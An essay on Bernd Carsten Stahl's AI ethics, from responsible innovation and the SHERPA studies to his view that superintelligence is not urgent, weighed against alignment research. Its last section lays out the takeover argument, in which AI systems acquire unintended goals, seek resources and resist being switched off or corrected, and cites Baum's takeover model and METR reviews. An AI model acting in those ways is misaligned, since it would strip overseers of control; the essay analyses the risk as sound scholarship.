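# Bernd Carsten Stahl's AI ethics and the debate over existential risk from AI

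## What is Stahl's approach to AI ethics, and what evidence is it built on?

Bernd Carsten Stahl is Professor of Critical Research in Technology at the University of Nottingham, where he studies the ethical and social problems of computing. In recent years he has mostly studied artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly systems that organisations already use, and has asked who gains from them, who loses, and who is accountable for what they do. He has written only a few pages on whether AI could endanger humanity, and in them he ranks that question below harms such as discrimination and unemployment.

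An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stahl also calls general AI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about a human level. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks, and the singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that its abilities grow explosively. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a research field largely concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Stahl works in AI ethics, which deals mostly with the moral problems of AI in use, such as bias, privacy and power.

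### From computer ethics to responsible innovation

Stahl came to AI from computer ethics, an academic field that got its name in the 1980s and whose scholars debated privacy, computer crime, software ownership and programmers' duties. On the University of Nottingham's *AI at Nottingham* pages, he says he spent ten years as an officer in the German army, began a doctorate in 1998, became a lecturer in Dublin and then, in 2003, joined the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester. He directed the centre from 2010 to 2022 and moved to Nottingham in October 2022.

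Much of his work in those years went into responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach to science policy that asks researchers and funders to consider consequences and involve the public while a technology is still being developed. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council sums it up in four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage, act. Anticipating means sketching several futures that a project might contribute to. In his 2021 book *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*, Stahl insists that this is not forecasting, which he considers nearly hopeless; he recalls the president of IBM who in 1943 expected a world market for perhaps five computers. Reflecting means questioning one's own aims and assumptions. Engaging means having a two-way conversation with the people a technology will affect, rather than only explaining the science to them. Acting means changing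 the research in response.

Stahl's own addition to responsible research and innovation (RRI) is "meta-responsibility". Research already involves many duties, split among ethics committees, data protection officers, funders and researchers, and he argues that somebody must be responsible for making those duties fit together. He belonged to the Human Brain Project, an EU research programme, from 2013 to 2023, and worked on RRI there and through ORBIT, a non-profit observatory that grew out of his projects and is now a company. A reviewer for the Fondazione Bassetti, which promotes responsible innovation and so is not a neutral source, credits him with an important role in both the theory and the practice of RRI.

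The 2021 book came out of SHERPA, an EU-funded study of the ethical and human rights problems of "smart information systems", meaning AI combined with the analysis of very large datasets. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists Stahl as the project's coordinator in *When AI, big data, ethics and human rights converge*. Eleven partners from six European countries took part, and the fieldwork was collaborative, often led by Stahl's colleagues.

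### Three meanings of AI

Stahl begins the book's argument by distinguishing three things he thinks people mean by "AI". One is machine learning, his main example of "narrow" AI. A system that has learned to tell cats from dogs, for instance, cannot look for cancer in pathology images until somebody retrains it. Machine learning raises ethical concerns because even experts cannot fully understand how it works, nobody can reliably predict its outputs, and it needs a lot of data.

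General AI did not exist when Stahl wrote, and he is agnostic about whether anyone could build it. He is interested in it because it raises questions about what intelligence is and what makes people human.

Stahl cares most about the remaining meaning, "converging socio-technical systems", which combine AI with sensors, robots, phones, companies and their customers. An Uber driver who takes instructions from her phone is part of such a system. These systems look autonomous, by which Stahl means only that they affect people in ways for which no identifiable person seems responsible. They also influence people's behaviour, often without their noticing, by determining which options they see, and can affect whole societies.

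Stahl's account of general AI is the weakest of the three. He at first equates it with "good old-fashioned AI", the programme of building intelligence out of symbols and logical rules, and he takes that programme's 65 years without success as a sign that its assumptions are wrong or that present computers cannot realise them. But symbol manipulation is only one method of pursuing the goal of general AI. Stahl partly recognises this later in the same chapter, where he allows that machine learning "may well hold the key to general AI", and two chapters on he says that AGI need not build on the older approach.

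### Flourishing as the standard

Sorting problems into kinds does not show how to respond to them, so Stahl uses human flourishing as his standard, meaning living well and realising one's potential. The idea goes back to Aristotle, but Stahl draws more directly on Terry Bynum, a philosopher of computing, who holds that people can flourish only in society, by doing what they are especially equipped to do and by reasoning well about their goals. Because people have different combinations of skills, they can flourish in many different ways. AI can serve flourishing, efficiency and profit, or social control, and Stahl does not treat these purposes as incompatible. A productive economy helps pay for good lives, and the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic were a form of social control that might save lives.

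Most AI ethics guidelines instead list principles, such as transparency, privacy and fairness, on the model of medical ethics. Stahl has two objections to this. First, medical ethics assumes that research has a good purpose, healing the sick, and regulates only the means, but nobody can assume that AI research has a good purpose. Second, a list of equal principles doesn't help when two of them conflict, as transparency and privacy easily do. He hopes that flourishing can provide a standard for weighing them against each other.

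The first complaint seems right, but flourishing does less to resolve the second than he suggests, as his answer to a question about autonomous weapons shows. An audience member at the book's launch asked how the standard applies to them. In a written reply in SHERPA's *An ecosystem perspective on the ethics of AI and emerging digital technologies*, Stahl agreed that being killed by such a weapon is incompatible with flourishing, which made him sceptical of them. He added that one could still make a legitimate argument, which he did not endorse, that the weapons might shorten or deter wars. Both sides can therefore appeal to flourishing, so the standard does not settle the dispute. Stahl would probably accept this, since he says in the book that whether people are flourishing cannot be settled in advance and needs continuing discussion.

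### The case studies and the Delphi survey

Stahl wanted to base his list of ethical issues on more than the literature, so he relied on two SHERPA studies to learn what people who work with AI have in mind when they talk about its ethics.

For one of them, Macnish, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *D1.1 Case studies*, examined ten fields in which organisations were using AI and big data. The team interviewed 42 people, at least two for each case, and tried to include one who understood the technology and one who managed its use. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) describes the organisations, which include a company that monitored its employees with networked devices, several municipalities, a large agribusiness, health insurers, an energy company, telecommunications firms, a developer of software for predicting supply-chain risks and a large scientific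 project. The researchers asked how these organisations perceive and deal with ethical concerns about the technology. The concerns overlapped a good deal across the fields.

That overlap calls for some caution because the team started with a checklist of 17 potential issues, which may explain part of the agreement. The team also chose its ten fields from a list of sixteen according to what its members knew about. Ryan and colleagues say they are not seeking universal findings. No organisation in their table appears to have been trying to build general AI.

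The other study was a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds and the organisers' summary of each round shapes the next. According to *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), the first round ran from October 2019 to January 2020, the second from March to August 2020 and the third in September and October 2020. The organisers invited 250 experts on ethics and AI from industry, policy, civil society and technical work. Of these, 93 opened the first survey and 41 gave usable answers.

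Each expert was first asked to name the three most important ethical or human rights problems with AI or big data. Further questions covered existing remedies, their strengths and weaknesses, better ideas and priorities. The experts most often raised lack of transparency, lack of human decision-making, lack of privacy and discrimination.

In the second round, the panel scored a fixed list of issues and 52 possible measures. Privacy and discrimination stayed near the top, joined by misuse of personal data, limits on freedom of information and effects on democracy. No one had named environmental damage in the first round, when the question was open, but the panel rated it among the key concerns once it was on the list. The first round is therefore an incomplete guide to what the experts consider important.

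Another surprise was that the panel scored regulatory measures lowest in round two, with none reaching the top fifteen, even though regulation, especially at European level, had been the most frequently discussed remedy in round one. In the final round the experts preferred systematic methods for testing AI systems, guidelines and toolkits for people who run AI projects, and dialogue with those affected. Stahl published the study with Laurence Brooks, Tally Hatzakis, Nicole Santiago and David Wright in a 2023 journal article, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*.

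Stahl used only the first round for the book. In group discussions, the team merged that round's answers with the case-study findings and arrived at 39 issues, which Stahl then matched with his three meanings of AI. The last column below shows how many of the 39 fall into each class.

| Meaning of AI | Class of issue | Examples | Issues from the fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Issues arising from machine learning | Privacy, bias, unreliable data, physical safety | 12 |
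| Converging socio-technical systems | Living in a digital world | Lost jobs, concentrated economic power, harm to democracy, military use | 26 |
| General AI | Metaphysical issues | Machine consciousness, superintelligence, the singularity, changes to human nature | 1 |

The exact numbers mean little, since the team listed "power asymmetries" and "unequal power relations" separately. The bottom row is more informative. Stahl lists six metaphysical issues, but only one, the "awakening" of AI, came out of the fieldwork. The other five, including superintelligence and the singularity, are not among the 39. The studies are therefore good evidence that people who ran or studied applied AI around 2019 were not thinking about superintelligence, but they did not test how likely or how serious such a development would be.

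### AI as an ecosystem

With 39 issues, dozens of proposed remedies, and many companies, regulators, professions and users involved, matching each issue to a remedy and someone responsible for it becomes unworkable. The parts also affect one another, so a remedy in one place can cause trouble in another. Stahl therefore treats AI as an ecosystem, a term management scholars had already borrowed from biology to describe firms that compete, cooperate and evolve together. The underlying claim, made in Stahl's *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* (2021), is that ethical issues arise when people use a technology in some organisation or society, never from the technology alone. The same tool can therefore have different effects in different settings.

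Stahl knows that the ecosystem metaphor has risks. People design markets and technologies, unlike natural ecosystems, and talk of evolution can make the current winners look inevitable. He therefore offers the comparison as a figure of speech, not a scientific description.

Stahl derives three requirements for anyone who wants to intervene from the ecosystem metaphor. First, they must draw a clear boundary by specifying which places, technologies and ethical aims the intervention covers, since an ecosystem has no natural edge and the observer has to choose one. Second, they need knowledge of ethics and procedures as well as engineering, and the capacity to apply it. Third, governance must allow for learning. Because nobody can foresee how the parts will react, rules should be provisional and reversible, and the people in charge should be able to admit a mistake and change course.

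In chapter 7, Stahl recommends using the word "AI" sparingly and naming the specific technology instead, or saying "emerging digital technologies" when the concern is broad. He argues that a research proposal that ignores social consequences should not count as excellent science and that funders should score it accordingly, rather than treating ethics as a form that researchers fill in at the start of a project. He wants measures of flourishing, even imperfect ones, and suggests adapting the UN's Human Development Index, its Sustainable Development Goals or human rights assessments. He also calls for a shared, regularly updated body of knowledge about what AI can do, and for regular public engagement in decisions about AI.

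The other recommendations depend on the last one, because somebody has to carry them out. Stahl argues that each ecosystem needs a central node, a body that makes sure everyone else's responsibilities are clear and workable. When he wrote, the European Commission wanted to strengthen the network of existing regulators, and the European Parliament had proposed a new agency for AI. Stahl does not choose between them, and draws instead on a plan by Doteveryone, a British non-profit, for an Office for Responsible Technology that would lend expertise to existing regulators. He does not want this body to regulate all of AI, partly because nobody can define the term well enough. Inside a company, the equivalent would be a "digital officer", modelled on the data protection officer, whom the firm pays but whose duties do not depend on the firm's interests.

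None of this came from the Delphi panel, which had ranked regulation last. Santiago and colleagues acknowledge that SHERPA departed from its experts' view when, based on its other research, it recommended a stronger EU regulatory framework and an EU agency for AI. SHERPA's *How can we ensure that AI is ethical and supports human rights?* lists five scenarios, 45 stakeholder interviews and an online survey with more than 300 respondents, besides the two studies above. Still, the central node is better read as a judgement by Stahl and his colleagues than as something the experts asked for.

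### A worked case: biased hiring software

Stahl mentions software that screens job applications several times in the book but doesn't analyze the case in full. An analysis using his approach might run as follows, with invented figures.

A company advertises a well-paid job online, and the advertising system shows the advert to 1,000 men and 500 women. One in ten applies, giving 100 male and 50 female applicants. A machine learning model trained on the company's past hires shortlists 30 of the men (30 per cent) and 5 of the women (10 per cent). The company's engineers notice the bias and retrain the model until it picks 20 per cent of each group. The model now passes any test of equal selection rates, but the shortlist has 20 men and 10 women because the system showed the advert to twice as many men.

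The technical fix worked, but men still outnumber women by two to one because the advertisement had skewed the applicant pool before the model processed any applications. Someone can find this problem only if they examine the whole path from advertisement to job offer, rather than the model alone. Stahl cites reports of algorithms that showed adverts for high-income jobs more often to men.

The requirement about knowledge exposes a different gap. The supplier understands the model but may never see how recruiters use its scores. The recruiters see a ranked list and may not know what the ranking leaves out, and an equality regulator may know the law but very little about machine learning. Stahl's central node is meant to close such gaps. Applicants also learn which phrases the software rewards, and the company's needs change, so a model that was fair in March may no longer be fair by September.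 Somebody therefore needs the authority to check it again and, if necessary, switch it off. Retraining can't settle a question Stahl raises about exactly this sort of software: who is answerable when it turns a candidate down?

Stahl concedes that a narrow focus often makes a problem easier to solve. His framework also has no rule for where to stop widening the focus, so an ecosystem analysis, unlike the correction of a model, has no clear end. But he does not ask anyone to choose between the two, and he says that attention to the broader context does not invalidate methods for building values into a design. The company in the example needs both the retrained model and someone whose job includes looking at the advertisement.

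## What does Stahl say about superintelligence, the singularity and human extinction?

Stahl has written roughly five pages on these subjects, nearly all in his 2021 book. He writes even less about human extinction. In the introduction, he mentions fears of AI "jeopardising humanity as a species", and in the fourth chapter he notes that a superintelligent AI might see people as competitors and destroy them. He doesn't say in either place how likely he thinks this is. Most of his discussion concerns general AI. He makes several claims about it on different grounds, so a reader could accept some and reject others.

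### The forecast

Stahl writes in chapter 2 that general AI arguably cannot cause ethical problems because it does not exist, so a book on AI ethics could "happily" ignore it. He discusses it largely because other people do. Films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* guide public discussion and, he thinks, engineers' choices, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking have made the idea of serious risk more credible. He does not discuss their arguments.

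Stahl is agnostic about whether anyone could build general AI, partly because he is not sure we understand natural intelligence and so doubts we would recognise the artificial kind. He is also unconvinced that current technologies could produce it, but admits that he can't prove this any better than anyone else can. His doubt draws partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1970s that symbols defined from the top down cannot fully capture the world. Stahl suspects that general AI has failed so far partly because its builders neglected what it is like to be a human living in a world.

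He is much less tentative about timing. In *Ethical Issues of AI*, the book's fourth chapter, he calls progress towards AGI "exceedingly slow". He therefore does not expect any technology that most of the expert communities would accept as AGI "during the coming decades". He presents the slowness as obvious and cites no measurements of progress or surveys of researchers. The closest he comes to evidence is in chapter 2, where he points out that voice recognition and internet search have fulfilled some of the early dreams of AI, yet few people would say that general AI is near. A car's navigation system, for example, can talk and remember the way to work, but it is nothing like Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

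Stahl's prediction is about what experts will accept as AGI, which is not quite the same as what machines will be able to do. He notes that the history of AI has involved "shifting goalposts". If experts keep raising the standard, his prediction could come true even if a machine takes over much of human intellectual work.

### From the forecast to the ranking

Stahl infers from the forecast that the metaphysical issues are "not particularly urgent". He adds that they do not drive policy the way discrimination or unemployment does, and that most policy documents omit them, on the unstated assumption that they need no policy. The organisations in the SHERPA studies did not work on them either.

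Of these points, only the forecast is a reason for the ranking. The others show only what people were paying attention to, and people can neglect a serious problem. Stahl writes that superintelligence is a staple of science fiction and that scholars probably fear seeming unserious if they discuss it. If he is right, some of the silence comes from embarrassment and is weak evidence of how much the subject matters. He mentions the fear in passing and does not draw that conclusion.

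Stahl says that the metaphysical issues are not urgent, but he does not say that they are unimportant. When he sorts the issues by time, he calls the metaphysical ones long-term, "if not perpetual". That description suits questions about consciousness or human nature, which philosophers have argued over for centuries without expecting a final answer. It suits superintelligence less well, because a machine that could destroy humanity would be a hazard that people either prevent or fail to prevent. Grouping it with those questions makes it look like another topic for philosophical reflection.

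Stahl's middle category of issues, living in a digital world, includes military use, criminal misuse and "unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts". He places these issues closer in time than the metaphysical ones. His low ranking therefore applies to dangers that depend on AGI, not to a catastrophe that people might cause with narrower systems.

### What a superintelligence would do

Stahl describes the singularity in a single paragraph, citing the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the idea and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for what it would lead to. He takes the idea to imply that a superintelligent machine would also become conscious and self-aware. He says contributors to the debate disagree about whether the machine would then be benevolent and improve human life, destroy us, or mostly ignore us.

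Stahl writes that such speculations "say more about the worldview of the speculator than anything else". He presumably means that an optimist will imagine a benefactor, while someone who sees life as a struggle will imagine a rival. This objection doesn't depend on his forecast, because guesses about a machine's motives could be projections even if the machine were only five years away. But Stahl asserts it without defending it. He does not address Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would be dangerous, or ask whether the arguments for one of the three outcomes are better than those for the others.

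Stahl gives two reasons for discussing the metaphysical issues. They provoke thought among the public as well as experts, because they touch on basic questions of ethics and humanity. Discussing them also forces people to be clearer about concepts that matter for present-day AI, such as autonomy, responsibility and the place of technology in a good society. He therefore uses general AI mainly as a thought experiment, and he develops the example of moral responsibility at length. Asking whether we could hold an AGI responsible for its actions leads to the practical question of whether we can hold a driverless car responsible now.

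### Why responsibility stays with people

On the accounts Stahl draws on, an agent is typically responsible for something only if it understands the situation, plays a causal role in what happens, is free to think and act, and has the power to act. Suppose a driverless car kills a cyclist. The car played a causal role and had the power to brake, but it is much harder to say whether it understood anything or was free in any sense that matters.

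Some philosophers have tried to avoid the difficulty with a "moral Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a person exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. In the moral version, a machine counts as a moral agent if an independent questioner recognises it as one. Stahl thinks this fails to address the issue. He had suggested in 2004 that a machine able to pass the original test could probably pass the moral one too.

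He also rejects an approach based on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. The problem seems to apply directly to driverless cars, and a utilitarian might expect a computer with enough data to calculate the best outcome at least as well as a person. Stahl replies that Philippa Foot devised the problem to show the limits of moral reasoning, especially utilitarian reasoning, and that it has no single correct answer for a machine to find. He agrees with Amitai and Oren Etzioni that existing standards of human responsibility can deal with such cases, so the cases do not show whether machines can be ethical.

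In Stahl's own account, ethics comes from the human condition. People develop it because they have bodies, can be hurt and will die, and because they can feel empathy with others who have similar hopes and fears. An AI would have to share these characteristics to be a moral agent, and Stahl says that no current system comes close to empathy. More computing power would not make an AI a moral agent, because computers have long been better than people at calculation but the two still differ in kind. People may decide to treat an AI as having some moral status anyway, as they have done with rivers or sacred objects.

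So in the case of the cyclist, nobody has to settle whether the car understood what it was doing. The car cannot fear death or feel for the person it hit, so the courts can leave it out of the inquiry and turn to the manufacturer and the operator under existing rules on accountability and liability. Stahl does not rule out artificial moral agents in the future, but he says they would have to be very different from current computing technologies. He finds combinations of people and machines, such as brain-computer interfaces, potentially more interesting because they begin with someone who is already a moral agent and may change what we can hold that person responsible for.

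Stahl's arguments about moral agency concern whether AI systems can be blamed. Even if he is right, they have no bearing on how much damage a more capable system could do, and he does not claim that they do. A car can kill someone even though it cannot be blamed, and Stahl accepts that AI systems have morally relevant consequences.

### A softer version in the paper on digital ecosystems

In his paper on computer ethics and the ethics of AI, which appeared online in July 2021, Stahl returns to AGI briefly and more cautiously, this time without giving a date. He writes that experts dispute whether AGI is achievable and, if it is, whether today's kind of digital computer could achieve it, so they also dispute how much attention the singularity and superintelligence deserve. He again observes that these questions "do not figure prominently" in policy discussions, but adds that they still interest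 scientists and others.

Elsewhere in the paper he is less neutral. He complains that the term "AI" has become too broad, covering everything from particular machine learning techniques to "fictional artificial general intelligence". He also calls AI a hype and an academic fashion, without denying its importance, and expects attention to peak and move to another technology. The paper came out in 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His prediction is part of his case for studying ecosystems instead of a single technology. On this view it matters little which technology comes next, because questions about privacy, safety and power will carry over. He took the case further in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (Stahl, 2023), where he asks what would make a whole AI ecosystem responsible.

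### Stahl and Eke on ChatGPT

ChatGPT led Stahl to revisit his list of issues. In September 2023, he and Damian Eke, a colleague at De Montfort University, published a systematic review, *The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2023). They explain that much of the discussion until then had been about students' essays and the authorship of research papers, and that they wanted a wider and more balanced picture.

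They began with three methods for spotting ethical problems in new technologies, all from the early 2010s, and merged their lists of issues. Because these lists were not made with AI in mind, they added one that the European Parliament had published in 2020. The combined list had 93 partly overlapping issues. For each one, they wrote a short explanation of how ChatGPT might make things better or worse, then scored the likelihood and size of the benefit and of the harm from 1 to 3. They multiplied likelihood by size to give each issue one score for benefit and another for harm, each up to 9. Each author checked the other's work.

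Thirty issues received the maximum score for harm and eleven the maximum for benefit. The serious harms fall into four groups: social justice and rights, individual needs, culture and identity, and the environment. They include bias, loss of autonomy, weaker accountability and the exclusion of people who lack access to the technology. The benefits are more miscellaneous and include health, the labour market, the financial system and animal welfare. When the authors subtracted harm from benefit, physical health showed a net benefit and accountability a net harm. Accountability scored badly because they expected powerful organisations to use ChatGPT to confuse public debate and escape scrutiny.

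Extinction appears nowhere in the article or its appendices. Superintelligence appears once, when Stahl and Eke summarise a classification by the philosopher Vincent Müller that includes it. For their own analysis they then chose the European Parliament's list, which has entries for democracy, energy, criminal law and "control" but none for superintelligence, so the issue was already excluded when they began scoring. They also decided to consider only immediate consequences of what ChatGPT could already do, to avoid "general speculation".

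The scoring would probably have kept extinction out of the top group in any case. The maximum severity score is 3, so human extinction could score no higher for severity than any other high-impact harm. If Stahl and Eke had judged it unlikely, it would have scored 1 × 3 = 3, less than the 4 for a moderately likely harm of moderate severity. They say that the scores reflect their own interpretations and that other researchers might reach different results. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to what two experienced ethicists worried about in ChatGPT in 2023, but it does not show that they weighed existential risk and found it small.

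Stahl and Eke do bring up AGI near the end of the article, among other open questions. They call it a highly contested term, but one that OpenAI openly promotes, and say that ChatGPT may raise questions about AGI's impact in the longer term. These lead to larger philosophical questions about the nature of reality and how AI may change our view of it. They consider such questions beyond the article's scope, but say they "may well turn out to be the most significant ethical implications of ChatGPT". A few paragraphs later, they mention AGI again as one of several "long-term philosophical questions" that progress in language models may bear on.

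This assessment gives the question more weight than "not particularly urgent", but it doesn't contradict the earlier one, since a question can be both distant and significant. The article has two authors, and nothing in it shows which of them wanted the assessment included. They mean that the question is philosophically significant. As in the 2021 book, AGI appears alongside questions about reality and human self-understanding, and the authors don't discuss machines that people might fail to control.

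### What he has written since

In November 2024, Noel Carroll, Jonny Holmström, Stahl and Nicolai Fabian published *Navigating the Utopia and Dystopia Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence*. They reject both extremes and want to harness AI's potential "while mitigating alarmism". They are writing about work and how people interact with machines, and the fears they describe are about automation, not extinction. They expect AI to displace some jobs and improve others by adding to what people can do.

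Three months later, Stahl published a paper of his own, *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl, 2025), on where the ethical qualities of a technology are located. He borrows the idea of an "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something that an object makes possible for a particular user, so it belongs to the relationship between the two. For example, a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting to an adult but perhaps not to a small child. Stahl adds that the surroundings also matter, since a bicycle affords travel on a road but not in a swamp.

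He applies this to students who use ChatGPT to write their essays. A university that bans ChatGPT and threatens heavy penalties helps make cheating one of the tool's affordances. If the university instead teaches students to use it openly and show what they contributed themselves, it becomes more of a study aid. As in his earlier work on ecosystems, Stahl concludes that the technology's good and bad sides are not built into it.

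The paper has one sentence on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stahl reports that researchers have described GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, as a significant step towards AGI, based on "rigorous scientific testing". His source is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. Just before this, he says that ChatGPT has passed initial tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think, but that it does not really understand its text as a human author does.

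That is quite different from "exceedingly slow", but Stahl neither endorses nor disputes the description, and he does not return to his forecast. The passage is about how ChatGPT challenges our perception of our own minds, and the sentence about GPT-4 is an illustration. He writes that people often find it hard to tell ChatGPT's text from human writing, so by his own suggestion of 2004 such a system might do well in a moral Turing test. His account of moral agency would not have to change, because he has never thought that passing such a test would make a machine responsible.

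Stahl also does not apply the idea of affordances to a system that escapes human control. The idea would not fit naturally, because he counts a possible harm as an affordance only if the user is aware of it and it forms part of what the user expects the technology to do. A machine that pursued an aim unknown to its user would be a different kind of problem, which the paper does not discuss.

Web searches found no statement by Stahl from 2024 to 2026 on AI safety as a field, the international AI summits or superintelligence, but the searches did not cover news archives. His University of Nottingham profile says he is currently particularly interested in the ecosystem metaphor and mentions none of these subjects. It is therefore unknown whether he still thinks AGI is decades away.

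## Do his reasons hold against the case made by alignment researchers?

The worry that machines might outsmart their makers goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Many alignment researchers started from the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that Stahl cites.

### The argument, step by step

First, AI systems become better than people at planning, research and persuasion. Second, they end up with goals that differ from the ones their makers intended. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. Today's training methods add a more specific worry. Developers reward a neural network for outputs that score well instead of writing a goal into it, and the network can score well for reasons they never had in mind.

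Third, the same intermediate steps help with very different goals. Almost any task is easier with more money, computing power and access, and a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. Fourth, people may be unable to stop or correct a system that is capable enough, and could lose control permanently.

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, applied this argument to the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He lists six abilities that a takeover might require: self-improvement, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He adds a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals. His deliberately simple model multiplies a probability for the six abilities by a probability for the goals, so the risk is small if either is small. He concluded that the language models of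 2024 fell well short of what a takeover might need.

Baum also distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the one Bostrom emphasised, a single system rapidly improves itself and takes over. In the other, people hand more and more of the economy to many connected systems, because each handover is profitable, until nobody can take the work back. Stahl's remarks on the singularity do not address this gradual version, which needs no intelligence explosion. It looks a lot like a failure of what he calls an AI ecosystem, since the harm comes from how the parts fit together and no identifiable person is responsible for it.

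### Has progress been slow?

Stahl's main reason for the low ranking is his 2021 forecast that progress would be "exceedingly slow" and that no AGI that most experts would accept would appear "during the coming decades". Progress has since been much faster than he predicted.

Some of the evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal performance data, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of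 the current speed-up to help from AI. Stahl calls the idea of AI that improves itself the "techno-optimistic" version of AGI. METR found a more modest form of this, in which AI helps people build better AI.

The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

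Work in mathematics shows more directly what the systems can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results on open problems and links to proofs that a computer can check. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so most attempts produced nothing that OpenAI published. Even so, "exceedingly slow" is no longer a fair description of progress in AI.

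The claim about timing is still open, because only five years of Stahl's "coming decades" have passed. In his defence, a theorem is about as well-defined as a task can be, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far METR's findings apply to messier work. Expert opinion was also divided when Baum reviewed it in 2024, and some researchers expected fundamental limits to deep learning, the technique behind current systems. That review predates the results of 2026, so it can't show what most experts think now.

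But AGI and superintelligence may be the wrong terms for judging the danger. Baum deliberately leaves them out of his analysis because a takeover would depend on what a system can do, not on which milestone it has reached. A system that excelled at hacking, planning and research could be dangerous while experts still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

Stahl gets some support from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two years earlier, Baum had recommended a very similar approach, which was to watch for warning signs and hold back the more aggressive measures unless those signs appear.

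A long wait for AGI would not by itself make the subject less urgent, because preparation also takes time. If AGI were 30 years away and reliable alignment methods took 25 years to develop, work would need to start within five years. Stahl could answer that early work may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Research done in 1980 on controlling symbolic AI, for example, would probably be of little use to people who now train neural networks. That reply was good when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, but it is weaker now that researchers can study the highly capable systems companies are building.

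### Symbols and neural networks

Stahl's habit of linking AGI to the older symbolic programme probably misled him. That programme's failure and Dreyfus's objection both count against AI built on symbols defined from the top down. Yet in the same chapter Stahl describes neural networks as a "bottom-up approach", which learns from data and assumes no such symbols.

His contrast between narrow and general AI is also dated. In 2024, Baum wrote that language models had shown remarkable capabilities on topics across perhaps the whole range of human discourse. These models may still not be general in Stahl's sense, but the gap between his two categories has narrowed a good deal.

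Part of his doubt still holds, because his point about what it is like to live in a world concerns more than symbols. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) develop a similar thought at length in *Talking existential risk into being*. They criticize what they call the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls it.

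They argue that the first half of this mistakes intelligence for a property of brain matter. In their view, intelligence belongs to whole people who share a life and its meanings with others, so the fact that the brain is a physical object doesn't show that a machine could be intelligent. They ask the reader to try explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles. They add that language models calculate which words are likely to appear together, which requires no understanding.

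### Why the alignment case needs no conscious machine

Even if all of that is right, the alignment argument still holds, because it concerns what systems do. None of its four steps requires a machine that is conscious or could be blamed. Westerstrand and colleagues complain that AI researchers treat even a thermostat as a simple case of intelligent behaviour. But a thermostat with the wrong setting overheats the house even though it understands nothing. Likewise, a proof can be correct whether or not the system that produced it understood any mathematics. By tying superintelligence to consciousness, Stahl makes the subject look more metaphysical than it has to be.

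The alignment case depends on two properties that Stahl puts at the top of his account of machine learning, opacity and unpredictability. In his book, these properties lead to bias and to decisions for which nobody is accountable. Alignment researchers start from the same properties and ask what happens as systems become more capable. If developers cannot read a network's goals from its inner workings, they have to infer them from its behaviour in tests, and it may behave differently elsewhere. The problem therefore begins in the category Stahl considers most immediate, although he places its worst outcome in the most distant one.

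Stahl could reply that this makes a separate programme on superintelligence unnecessary, because work on transparency and accountability would serve both purposes. That work would help, but the alignment problem is mostly about knowing how a model will act in a situation that nobody has tested, which is different from knowing why it rejected one job applicant.

### What silence in the case studies can prove

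The silence of the organisations in SHERPA's studies is decent evidence that the systems they used were not causing anyone to lose control around 2019, but very weak evidence about systems that did not yet exist. A town council that uses software to plan its services has no particular reason to know where research at the leading laboratories is heading.

The topics organisations discuss have also changed. Anthropic now publishes assessments of its models' misaligned conduct, and it let METR examine how far AI is speeding up its research. If organisations' silence supported the low ranking in 2021, this change counts against it.

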